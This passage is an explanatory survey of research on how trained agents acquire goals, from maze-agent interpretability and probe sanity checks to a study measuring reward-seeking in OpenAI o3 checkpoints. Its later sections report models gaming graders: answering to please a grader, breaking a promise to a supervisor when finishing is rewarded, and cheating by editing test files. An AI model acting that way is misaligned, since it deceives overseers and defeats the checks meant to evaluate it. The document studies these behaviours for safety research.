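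However, the pattern in its choices doesn't prove that the network contains separate goals. A single calculation that made nearby cheese more attractive and distant cheese less so could produce the same pattern. The word "corner" also need not describe anything in the network. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested whether a mouse of this kind simply tends to go up. They gave it a choice between going up and going left, towards its goal, and it chose left with 96% probability. This counts against a simple habit of going up, but the result comes from only one maze.

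The channels alone don't explain why the mouse sometimes goes to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere, because they track the cheese whether or not the mouse goes to it. When the researchers swapped in values from a maze with the cheese near the corner, the mouse went to that location, but it ignored values that indicated cheese far from the corner. Something later in the network must reduce the influence of cheese far from the corner, but Mini and colleagues didn't identify it.

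The researchers' best predictions of the mouse's choices came from distances in the maze, which can be measured without looking inside the network. Looking inside let them change where the mouse went, but they didn't use the network's channels to predict in which mazes it would go to the corner.

### Explanations of random networks

Mini and colleagues chose the 11 channels by eye, which is risky because anyone who looks through enough pictures will find patterns in some of them. If a researcher tested 128 channels that had nothing to do with cheese, and accepted any result with less than a 5% probability of occurring by chance, about six would still appear to track the cheese.

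In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare this problem with a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed related to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

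Méloux and colleagues argue that methods for explaining neural networks produce similar results. They took BERT, a language model, and replaced its trained parameters with random ones. They then fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and trained a probe to use the network's internal states to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probe did better than guessing, even though the network had learned nothing about films or language.

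A random network still turns different words into different numbers, so a classifier trained on those numbers can learn to separate the reviews. A successful probe shows only that the information is available, not that the network uses it.

The obvious remedy is to apply the same method to random networks and require the trained one to do better. Méloux and colleagues turn this into a statistical test. Let $T_{\text{obs}}$ be the score of an explanation of the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, and let $T_1, \ldots, T_B$ be the scores the method gets on $B$ random networks. The estimated p-value is

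$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where $\#$ counts the random networks that score at least as well as the trained one. A low value means that random networks rarely do so well. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a single random network that matched the trained one would push the result above the usual limit of 0.05.

They tried this with 20 random versions of BERT. Probes that classified reviews as positive or negative beat guessing at every layer of the trained network, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test at the middle layers, although their advantage over probes on the random networks was much smaller than their advantage over guessing.

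Méloux and colleagues call this "a very low bar", because an explanation can beat random networks and still be wrong. They think the deeper problem is that the evidence often fits more than one explanation, so the explanation isn't what they call *identifiable*. For example, a network may have two pathways that can each produce the same behaviour, so finding either one can seem to explain it. If researchers disable one, the other may take over, which makes the disabled pathway look unimportant. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers say exactly which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they are considering and how they will measure errors. They also recommend reporting uncertainty, as in a medical trial.

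Interventions can have these problems too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) examined a popular tool that breaks a network's activity into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper compared fully trained versions of the tool with versions that had some parts fixed at random values. The partly random versions scored almost as well on how easily people could interpret the features (0.87 against 0.90) and on how well the features worked in probes (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly higher on a test of editing the network through its features (0.73 against 0.72). A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that the tool has found the features the network uses.

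The maze study holds up fairly well against these criticisms. It is hard to see how a random network could move competently through a maze to whichever square a researcher picked, so redirecting the mouse is much stronger evidence than a successful probe. The researchers also tested a prediction that swaps between mazes with the cheese in the same place would change nothing, and they reported that it partly failed. But steering a network through one component doesn't show that no others are involved, and moving the real cheese gave direct evidence that others were.

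In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation *behaviourally* faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily* faithful if its intermediate steps also match those inside the network. "The mouse weighs three distances" describes the mouse's behaviour fairly well, but nobody has shown that the network calculates any of those distances. The account of the cheese-tracking channels describes one intermediate step, but not the steps that turn it into a choice. Taufeeque and colleagues' study of the Sokoban agent came closer to describing the whole process.

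### Looking for goals in newer agents

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for a goal inside a language model. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a small grid and told it to move to a goal square one step at a time. Because the prompt stated the goal, the experiment could test whether researchers can find a goal they already know about, but it wasn't a case of goal misgeneralization.

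They trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's internal states. On grids 11 squares wide, the best probe identified 75.7% of the squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a simpler linear probe. The reconstructed maps were imprecise, but even on the largest grids, the probe's top prediction for the goal's location was off by less than two squares on average.

The researchers then checked whether the model's moves were correct on the reconstructed map, and on average 82.5% were. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were correct on the reconstructed one, which suggests that the model sometimes took a wrong turn because it had the wrong locations for things. Some of this agreement must be due to chance, since two of the four possible moves often lead closer to the goal. About 87% of the model's moves were correct on the real grid, so the reconstructed map predicted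 the moves less well than the map in the prompt did. The match improved when the researchers allowed several possible locations for the model and the goal, but this also makes it easier for any move to count as correct.

Arghal and colleagues also tried to change the model's choices by replacing some of its internal states with states from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. Replacing a single layer's states at the points in the text where the probes had found the goal's location had no effect on the model's choices. Its choices changed only when the researchers replaced the states in every layer at once, and only at the text of the map or just before the model gave its move. The researchers describe these experiments as preliminary and say that establishing a causal link remains an open problem.

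The model was also drawn to keys. When researchers put a useless key in some grids, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. The researchers suspect the model had learned from its training data that keys help players make progress in games. The probes weren't designed to detect this attraction, since they sorted squares into categories such as "goal", "wall" and "open" and had no category for keys. A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect, which is a serious limitation when nobody knows which unintended goal an agent has learned.

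One alternative is to train agents that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes agents whose policies are decision trees, which choose each move by answering a series of simple questions about what the agent observes. In one example, a small game, the goal is always in the top-right corner and the lava never moves. Designers can check whether any question in the tree depends on where the goal is. If none does, they know the agent can't be following the goal, even before anyone moves the goal. A later tree solved versions of the game with the goal and lava in varying places, and people could still read it. This method replaces the network with a tree, so it doesn't help with agents that are networks, like the mouse or GPT-OSS-20B.

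## Which explanation predicts behaviour in new situations?

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to see what their agents would do, but an engineer would rather know beforehand. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict the choices of almost 300 maze agents from a description of each agent's training, without looking inside any of the networks.

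### Red rings and black crosses

Each agent saw a picture of a small maze and had to walk to an object in it. Reaching the object earned 1 point, and every other step lost the agent 0.1. The object was a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus sign or ring, which makes twelve possible goals. Some agents trained on one goal for 3 million steps. Others then trained on a second goal for another 3 million. Some mazes also contained a distractor, a different object that earned nothing. Brown and Young call each sequence of training stages a *pipeline*, and they count 190 distinct pipelines in a data set of 298 agents.

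If an agent trains only in mazes with a red cross, it earns the same reward by going to red things, to crosses or to whatever object is there. To tell these tendencies apart, the researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects. They used 24 objects, including a new colour and two new shapes, which gives 276 pairs. For each pair, they ran 100 episodes and recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

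Training did not require each agent's choices to be consistent. An agent could have favoured A over B, B over C and C over A. To check, the researchers scored every object for each agent using the Elo system, which ranks chess players, and fitted the scores to three quarters of the agent's pairs of objects. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties, the agent more often reached the object with the higher score. This figure measures how consistent each agent was, not how well anyone could predict its choices from its training. But it is a reason to describe the agents as having preferences, since a short list of scores predicted choices that weren't used to fit them.

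Shape usually mattered more than colour. The agent trained on red crosses, for example, strongly preferred crosses to red things. One exception was the agent trained on red diamonds, which strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence of any feature.

Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses learned to value crosses, but it kept strong preferences for blue things and for diamonds. This is probably because the second-stage mazes contained nothing blue and no diamonds, so these preferences did not reduce its reward. The same pattern appeared across the two-stage agents. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports something similar in language models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-3 families. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, generally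 established the models' values, and later training on preferences between answers rarely realigned them.

The outcome was different when the two goals shared a feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young predict these preferences with a method they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes, and simulates how training would change them.

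Let $\phi$ be a list of ones and zeros that records which features an object has, and let $w$ be the ten numbers, or weights. The value of the object is

$$V(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w$$

Here $S$ is the *saliency matrix*, a table of numbers that determines how quickly each feature gains value in training and how far learning about one feature affects another. If a maze contains objects $a$ and $b$, the predicted probability that the agent reaches $a$ first is

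$$P(a) = \frac{e^{V(a)}}{e^{V(a)} + e^{V(b)} + 1}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither object.

To simulate a stage of training, the method changes $w$ in small steps that make the agent more likely to reach the goal. An extra term in the objective favours some randomness, which stops the goal's value from rising beyond a target of $1/\tau$. If there is no distractor and training continues until the value reaches the target, the new weights are

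$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi_g \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{T}\phi_g \rVert^2}\; S^{T}\phi_g$$

where $w_0$ is the old set of weights and $\phi_g$ describes the goal. The top of the fraction is the gap between the target and the goal's present value. The vector $S^{T}\phi_g$ gives the direction of the change, and dividing by its squared length makes the step just long enough to close the gap. Mathematicians call this a projection: of all the weights that would give the goal its target value, the formula picks the ones nearest to the old weights. For a second stage, one applies the formula again, starting from the result of the first.

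Suppose that $S$ multiplies every shape by 2 and every colour by 1, that the target value is 5 and that all weights start at zero. For a red cross, the direction of change is 2 for "cross" and 1 for "red", and its squared length is $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$. The gap between the target and the starting value is also 5, so training gives "cross" a weight of 2 and "red" a weight of 1. The red cross is then worth 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. A black cross is worth 4 and a red ring is worth 1. The model predicts that when the agent reaches one of these two, it will reach the cross about 95% of the time.

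Every goal in training was both red and a cross, so the reward did not favour shape over colour. The preference comes entirely from $S$. If $S$ treated shapes and colours alike, the black cross and the red ring would each be worth 2.5, and the model would predict an even split. In the toy version of CoinRun, the agent likewise went right because its network registered direction more strongly than the coin.

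Suppose the agent then trains on red rings. A red ring is already worth 1, so the gap is only 4, and this second stage gives "ring" a weight of 1.6 and raises "red" to 1.8. A black ring is now worth 3.2, compared with 4 if the agent had trained only on red rings. The weight for "cross" is still 2. The agent should therefore choose a black cross over a black ring about 69% of the time, even though its latest training was on rings. If the stages had come in the opposite order, it should choose the ring 69% of the time.

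Psychologists call a similar effect in animals *blocking*. An animal that has learned to expect food when a light comes on learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. Brown and Young drew on the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, which predicts blocking.

### How well the predictions did

The researchers fitted $S$, $\tau$ and the starting weight to the choices that trained agents had made. All the agents share these 57 numbers. The fitted target value was about 1.4, and the example uses 5 only for convenience.

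They compared the full method with an order-blind version, which ignores the order of the stages, and a memoryless version, which considers only the last stage. The loss in the table is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and predicted choices, so lower is better and zero is a perfect match.

| Version | Loss on pipelines left out of the fit | Loss on two-stage agents, fitted to one-stage agents | Preferred object predicted correctly |
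|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.153 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Order-blind | 0.155 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| Memoryless | 0.207 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| Equal chance for each outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

The last column covers the same agents that the researchers used for the fit, which makes the method look better than it is. The effect is probably small, because the full version's loss was nearly the same on the fitted agents (0.151) as on pipelines left out of the fit. A stricter comparison, which excludes episodes where an agent reached neither object, lowers the full version's accuracy to 79.0%.

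The memoryless version did much worse than the other two, so knowing an agent's latest goal isn't enough to predict its choices. The order-blind version did almost as well as the full one, so most of these choices depended on which goals an agent had trained on and hardly at all on their order. Order had strong effects when two goals shared a feature, as in the example with the rings. Brown and Young conclude that such effects are real but account for little of the overall variation, and that their method may not capture them fully.

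The second column shows the most impressive result for predictions from history. The researchers fitted the method only to agents trained with one goal, but could then use it to predict the preferences of agents trained with two.

### Where the saliency matrix comes from

Someone who favours selection explanations can fairly count this as a success. The method starts from the goals an agent trained on and simulates what reward would strengthen, without tracing any computation through the network. But the researchers got $S$ by watching trained agents choose between objects outside their training distribution, not from the training record. From the goals and rewards alone, they would have had to guess whether shape or colour would matter more to the agents' choices.

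The matrix summarises what this kind of network learns easily from these pictures. On the strength scale that Brown and Young derive from it, "cross" scores 8.9, "red" 4.5, "diamond" 3.5 and "black" 1.6. The higher score for "red" than for "diamond" fits the exceptional agent that responded more strongly to red than to diamonds. Earlier research also found that convolutional networks, which apply the same small grids of weights across an image, tend to rely on shape.

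This doesn't make $S$ a mechanistic explanation. The researchers didn't find the part of any network that responds to crosses, and they would have obtained the same matrix whichever parts produced that response. $S$ is closer to one of the priors in Mallen and Shlegeris's model.

A theory of what networks learn easily might one day replace some of this fitting. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, analyse an idealised learner that weighs performance against simplicity. After $n$ episodes it favours, to a good approximation, the kind of policy with the smallest value of

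$$nG + \lambda \log n$$

Here $G$ is the policy's *regret*, the amount by which its average return falls short of the best possible. The number $\lambda$ measures complexity, and is low if the parameters can vary in many ways without much effect on performance.

Suppose a simple policy that heads for a corner has a regret of 0.1 and a complexity of 5, while a policy that finds the cheese has no regret and a complexity of 20. The formula favours the corner policy for roughly the first 1,040 episodes and the cheese policy after that. The regret term grows faster than the complexity term, so the corner policy's errors eventually outweigh its simplicity.

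Elliott and colleagues then trained a real network in a small maze, with the cheese in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the rest. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally it went straight to the cheese. At each change, regret fell sharply and the estimated complexity rose. Stopping training in the middle stage would have produced a corner-seeking agent, even though the cheese was placed at random in most episodes. But the theory doesn't yet allow predictions from history alone, because the researchers estimated the complexity from the network as it trained.

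### Constraints on development

Some biologists make a similar complaint about explanations that rely on natural selection alone. The basic structure of the tetrapod limb has changed little across a huge range of species. The structure's advantages could explain this, but so could a *developmental constraint*: the way embryos grow may make other structures difficult or impossible to produce.

Rama (2025), in *Function and Selection Beyond Externalism*, argues that the selected-effects theory is inadequate if it treats selection only as an outside force sorting random variations. A selected trait has to develop again in each generation, so development helps explain why it persists as well as how it first arose.

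Rama also asks us to imagine that stripes had never helped zebras survive. Other animal patterns, such as leopard spots, suggest that developing tissue might produce stripes anyway. The stripes would then have no selected-effects function, but they would not be a lucky accident, because the way the tissue develops would explain them. The agents' preference for shape is similar. In mazes with a single red cross, following shape earned no more than following colour, yet the preference was systematic across agents with different goals.

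A selected-effects theorist such as Garson, who treats selection as only part of the explanation, can accept all of this. Rama's criticism applies only to people who exclude other causes. The comparison between developmental constraints and the saliency matrix is also imperfect, because a developmental constraint can rule a trait out completely, while the matrix only makes some preferences develop faster than others. The agent trained on red diamonds shows that a preference for colour could still prevail.

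### Changing what training selects

If selection explanations are right about causes, changing what training selects should change the goal an agent learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this by changing which mazes agents trained on. Their method is to concentrate on the mazes where the agent has most to gain. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a maze $\theta$ is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

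where $V$ is the expected return and $\pi'$ ranges over all policies. *Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest when an adversary chooses the mazes. An agent that always goes to the corner has little regret on average if the cheese is rarely anywhere else. But an adversary can show it only the rare mazes, and if scores run from 0 to 1, its regret there may be as high as 1.

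The researchers prove that this removes the problem in principle. A policy that can see the whole maze could act optimally in every one, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of that, the agent's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on every mix of mazes the adversary could have chosen, including whatever mix it encounters after release. The adversary has to choose mazes for high regret instead of low scores, because otherwise it could fill the training with unsolvable mazes, where the score is low but the regret is zero.

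The experiments used three small grid games. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner, in the second it was usually on a dish, and the third had keys and chests. The reward rule, the type of network and the basic learning algorithm stayed the same, while the share of mazes in which the true goal and the substitute called for different behaviour ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

Agents trained on randomly drawn mazes pursued the substitute in the corner and keys games until about 10% of the mazes separated the two goals. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent this. The researchers also tested two regret-based methods. One stored mazes with high estimated regret and trained agents on them repeatedly, and the other also edited the stored mazes to make new ones. With either method, 1% was enough in the corner game. When the researchers computed each maze's exact best score,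 the editing method did well in all three games, even when only 1 in 100,000 mazes separated the goals.

That exact score usually won't be available. When the researchers estimated it from the best result the agent had achieved in a maze, the editing method did worse than random mazes in the keys game. Mazes with many keys and few chests gave the agent little chance of a high score by luck, so the estimate understated how much better the agent could have done. The methods also need mazes that separate the two goals. If no training maze did, the adversary could help only if its edits could create one.

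These experiments are good evidence for the causal part of selection explanations, because agents with the same kind of network learned a different goal when the researchers changed the training. But the researchers' theorems don't predict that 1% of mazes would be enough with a dish but too few with a corner. That difference probably depends on how easily the network learns each substitute, which is again a fact about the learner rather than the reward.

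### A fair contest

Both studies used small mazes, and each used only one type of network. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, so their results don't show how much agents with the same history differ by chance. They used a single training algorithm, but language models may need a separate saliency matrix for each training method. *Value Drifts* reports that different algorithms for preference training gave models different values, even when the preference data was the same.

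Neither study compared predictions based on training history with predictions based on the network's internal workings. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) made a comparison of this kind in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, though with supervised learning. They trained 270 small transformers, the type of network used for language models, to classify strings of brackets. Each training string had either equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, correctly nested, or unequal numbers, so a model could succeed by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. The two rules gave different answers on the test strings, which had equal numbers in the wrong order, such as ")(".

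The researchers tried three methods of predicting which models would follow the nesting rule. The first used only training settings (the network's depth and width, and the strength of a penalty on large parameters). The second checked whether any of the network's *attention heads* picked out the places where too many brackets had closed, using only strings like those in training. Attention heads are components that control how much the network draws on each earlier symbol. The third method used general statistics about the heads. The table gives the probability that each method ranks a model that follows the nesting rule above one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance.

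| Evidence | New models with familiar settings | Models with unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Heads that track the nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Training settings were by far the better predictor when the researchers had already seen other models with the same settings, but they were almost useless for new settings. They also can't distinguish models that differ only by chance. In a second experiment, 79 models with identical settings learned to turn statements into questions, and some generalised differently from others. An attention head that located the main verb's auxiliary, such as "does", predicted, with a score of 0.76, which rule a model would follow.

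A prediction of this kind can succeed even when the mechanistic explanation behind it is wrong. When Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns in the bracket models, those with one type of nesting-related head followed the nesting rule *more* closely. The head was a sign that a model followed the rule, even though it made the model follow the rule less closely.

Internal states that cause a model's behaviour may still predict it better than states that don't. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predicted whether language models would answer correctly after a change such as replacing dollar signs with lira signs in a question about prices. Their best method took an internal state with a known causal role from the model's run on the new question, copied it into runs on other questions, and checked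 whether the answers changed as expected. It beat earlier methods by 13.84% on average. However, the method predicts mistakes, and an agent with the wrong goal may be making none by its own standard. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting generalisation failures as a significant challenge for current methods.

A fair contest about goals could use agents like Brown and Young's, with several training runs for each pipeline. Both sides would first study the same group of agents, including their choices in test mazes, because the history side needs those choices to fit $S$. Then they would make predictions about new agents. The history side would get the full record of goals, rewards and settings, but not the starting parameters, which would let it recompute the network. The other side would get the trained network and could run and edit it in training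 mazes, but not in test mazes, because running it there would reveal the answer.

Some of the new agents should come from familiar pipelines and others from pipelines or network designs that neither side has seen, because the bracket experiment suggests that a different side could win on each group. Someone from neither side should choose the test mazes, and both sides should submit probabilities before anyone runs the agents. A third entrant could combine the two kinds of evidence. *How Do Selection Theorems Relate To Interpretability?* proposes finding a structure in one network, working out what in its environment selected for it, and then looking for the same structure in other networks. The theorems that would justify these steps don't exist yet, but an entrant could try the approach without them.

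The scoring should reward both accuracy and honest uncertainty. Suppose eight out of ten agents from one pipeline prefer crosses to red things. The history side can't tell the ten apart, so its best prediction is an 80% chance of preferring crosses for each agent, which gives an average squared error of 0.16. If the other side makes a separate prediction for each agent with 90% confidence and gets eight right, its error is 0.17, which is slightly worse. With nine right, its error falls to 0.09.

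## What if the agent pursues the reward itself?

Explaining the mouse by its training requires mentioning reward, but explaining it by its network can instead refer to channels that track cheese. With some language models, both explanations may need to mention reward. Language models learn from text what reinforcement learning is, and some reason about the *grader*, the process that scores their work. If such a model acts on what it predicts the grader will reward, then it represents reward internally, and that representation helps cause its next action.

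Pietroski's imaginary kimu climb their hill because they like red, although selection favoured the habit because it kept them away from predators. An agent that models its grader is like a kimu that knows about the predators and climbs the hill to avoid them.

Even if an agent pursues reward itself, explaining its behaviour by selection differs from explaining it by how the agent works. Past rewards shaped the model, but its actions are guided by its present belief about what earns reward, which may be false. If researchers can change that belief without changing the past rewards, they can measure how much of the behaviour depends on the belief.

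### Seeking reward and exploiting it

*Reward-seeking* means acting on beliefs about what the grader will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research report the most direct attempt so far to measure it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). For them, a grader can be a reward model in training, an evaluator in a test or a monitor after release. An agent that earns a lot of reward without representing any of these, such as a mouse that simply heads for cheese, isn't a reward-seeker.

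Reward-seeking also differs from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't want. A coding model might learn to mark every difficult test as one to skip. This could be a habit that training strengthened because it worked, with no thought of a grader behind it. Conversely, a reward-seeker might do honest work because it expects the grader to notice cheating. The team's summary for OpenAI's research blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), stresses that neither tendency implies the other. If both models became convinced that the tests no longer affected their scores, the one with the habit would probably keep skipping them, while the reward-seeker would work on whatever it now thought was scored.

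A *terminal* reward-seeker wants the grader's approval for its own sake, while an *instrumental* one wants it because it helps with something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Mallen and Shlegeris's schemers are instrumental reward-seekers. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both kinds, and it applies to a model in a given type of situation. For example, a model might think about graders when it writes code but not when it chats.

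Training on a few levels that separated the coin from the end of the level could change what the CoinRun agent pursued. No training episode can separate a reward-seeker's goal from reward in this way, because reward is its goal. A reward-seeker that understands the grader will do whatever the grader favours and score well. If it misjudges the grader and loses reward, training may correct its belief about the grader without changing its motive.

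### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it is pursuing the reward. Højmark and colleagues asked a version of OpenAI's o3 model for a random odd number, but the prompt contained a stray block of text describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader, and answered 4. They chose this example because it is striking. Written reasoning is also an unreliable measure, because a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, and what it writes often doesn't match what it then does.

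Another drawback of simply telling a model what the grader wants is that the model may suspect a test. When the researchers tried this with GPT-5.5, it treated the conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote code in the users' preferred style. Another model sided with the users, reasoning that graders would reward that choice. Seeking reward can therefore make a model look loyal to users.

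The researchers instead put the belief into the model's parameters through *synthetic document finetuning*, in which a model trains to predict the text of invented documents that treat some claim as true. For each preference, they used about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and company style guides. The documents described what the grader or another party preferred. The researchers tried to keep out any account of an AI acting on those preferences, because the model might have copied that behaviour regardless of who wanted it.

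The preferences concerned harmless choices of style in the programming language Python, such as whether to build a list with a one-line *comprehension* or a longer loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and which of two ways to handle errors. The researchers tested conflicts between the grader's preferences and those of users, those of OpenAI's leadership, or the requirements of a fictional European Union law. They expected the law to matter least.

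The researchers first tried instilling one preference at a time, which failed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law favoured comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership would endorse the law, so it wrote comprehensions. They call this *belief transfer*. Because of it, a model that starts writing comprehensions after learning that the grader likes them might be seeking reward, or might have concluded that users like them too.

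The beliefs therefore have to be *contrastive*. The researchers train two copies of a model, each of which learns that the grader and another party want opposite things:

| Copy | Grader prefers | Users prefer | A reward-seeker writes | A model serving users writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | comprehensions | loops | comprehensions | loops |
| Second | loops | comprehensions | loops | comprehensions |

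Let $p_1$ be the rate of comprehensions in the first copy and $p_2$ the rate in the second. The measure is the *log-odds gap*:

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 1.39 − (−1.39), or about 2.8. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference, and a negative gap means it follows the other party's. If the model tends to write comprehensions no matter who wants them, that tendency raises both rates and largely cancels out of the gap.

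The researchers use log-odds because a difference in percentages has little room to grow near 0% or 100%. A rise from 98% to 99.5% is about as large on this scale as a rise from 50% to 80%. A rate of exactly 100% would make the log-odds infinite, so they estimate each rate as $(k+1)/(n+2)$, where $k$ is the number of programs with the feature and $n$ is the total. If all 300 programs have the feature, the estimate is 301/302.

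### Checking the method on known targets

Nobody knows in advance whom an ordinary model is trying to please, so the researchers made three models whose aims they knew. They instructed gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to act for the grader, for users or for OpenAI's leadership, and kept the runs in which it did so. They then had it rewrite its reasoning in those runs so that pleasing that party appeared as its own aim, and trained a separate copy on the results for each party.

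On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. For the model trained to please the grader, swapping the preferences of grader and users changed its rate of using comprehensions by 81 percentage points. In three other sets of coding tasks, however, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that model's training, not to the measurement. The original model, gpt-oss-120b, already leaned towards the grader, and the model trained to please users had learned its role least well. Its gaps had still moved towards users compared with the original's. The explanation is plausible, but it means that the check is better for comparing versions of a model than for judging one model alone.

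### What happened as o3 trained

The researchers then applied the method to four *checkpoints*, versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points during reinforcement learning. This training was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't show how the finished product behaves. The researchers had to train 36 separate copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of parties, every style feature and both directions.

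Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was compared with. Gaps between the other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python problems and smaller or uncertain on some longer tasks.

Later checkpoints might recall the documents better. The flat results for the other parties don't rule this out on their own, because a model that treated users and leadership alike would show no gap however well it recalled the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and others, including later checkpoints' longer reasoning, and found that none adequately accounted for the growth.

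The researchers also tested honesty, since quotation marks matter little to anyone. In one task, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but the work then turns out to require it. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
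|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap in log-odds is about 0.75 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that its answers were usually graded on whether the tests passed, and it made the promise and broke it.

The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so these figures don't show that the documents taught it to lie. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, but learning that the leadership demands honesty while the grader rewards finishing the task barely changed how often it broke the promise. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting point, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty. The late checkpoint also showed a much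 larger gap than the early one in a second test, in which a model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a report to a regulator.

Both late copies had received the same rewards during o3's training, so those rewards can't explain why one usually broke its promise and the other usually kept it. Training on documents also gave the copies different histories, but it adjusted their parameters to predict text. It never rewarded either copy for breaking or keeping a promise, so it didn't select for either behaviour. The copies behaved differently because they had different beliefs about the grader. The rewards may still explain why such beliefs influenced the late checkpoint so much more than the early one.

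### Models trained to cheat

Redwood Research supplied two more models, versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Their training rewarded any program that passed its tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the files containing the tests.

The version of gpt-oss-120b that cheated also responded more to the grader's preference about whether to write comprehensions or loops. On short Python problems, its average shift towards that preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. These averages cover the comparisons with users, leadership and EU law. Learning only a fixed trick would probably not affect this choice, and the documents never mentioned editing test files, so the model seems to have learned something broader than the trick.

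The effect in Kimi K2.5 was much weaker, a rise from 2 points to 15. This fits Redwood Research's earlier impression that the model had absorbed its training less thoroughly and reasoned less about reward, so it mildly supports the measure. In the task with the broken promise, however, the coding style of the cheating version of Kimi K2.5 did not clearly move towards the grader.

### How far to trust the measurement

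Højmark and colleagues draw conclusions about a model from the behaviour of altered copies of it. They assume that the documents changed only the intended beliefs, but they didn't compare the copies with the original across a wide range of unrelated prompts. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up by members of the team, describes a case where this kind of assumption failed. The researchers wanted Kimi K2.5 to believe that developers would erase some of its knowledge if it scored too well on a test. The altered model sometimes concluded that the erasure had already happened, and did badly because it thought it wasn't clever enough.

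A small gap in a new model is hard to interpret. It could mean that the model doesn't seek reward, or that training didn't instill the beliefs, since the researchers had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. Models could often answer direct questions about what the grader preferred and still fail to use that knowledge in a complicated task. This is a problem because reward-seeking could do the most harm in long, complicated tasks, and most of the study's tasks were short.

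Other limits affect what a large gap means:

- The documents for one party might have been more believable or more appealing than those for another. This could bias a single measurement, though not the change from one checkpoint to the next.
- The comparison covers only the parties the researchers chose. OpenAI's published rules for its models, for example, might influence a model more than the grader does.
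- The models used to check the method learned their aims from a small amount of data, perhaps superficially. Detecting an aim that a long training run has built up could be a different problem.
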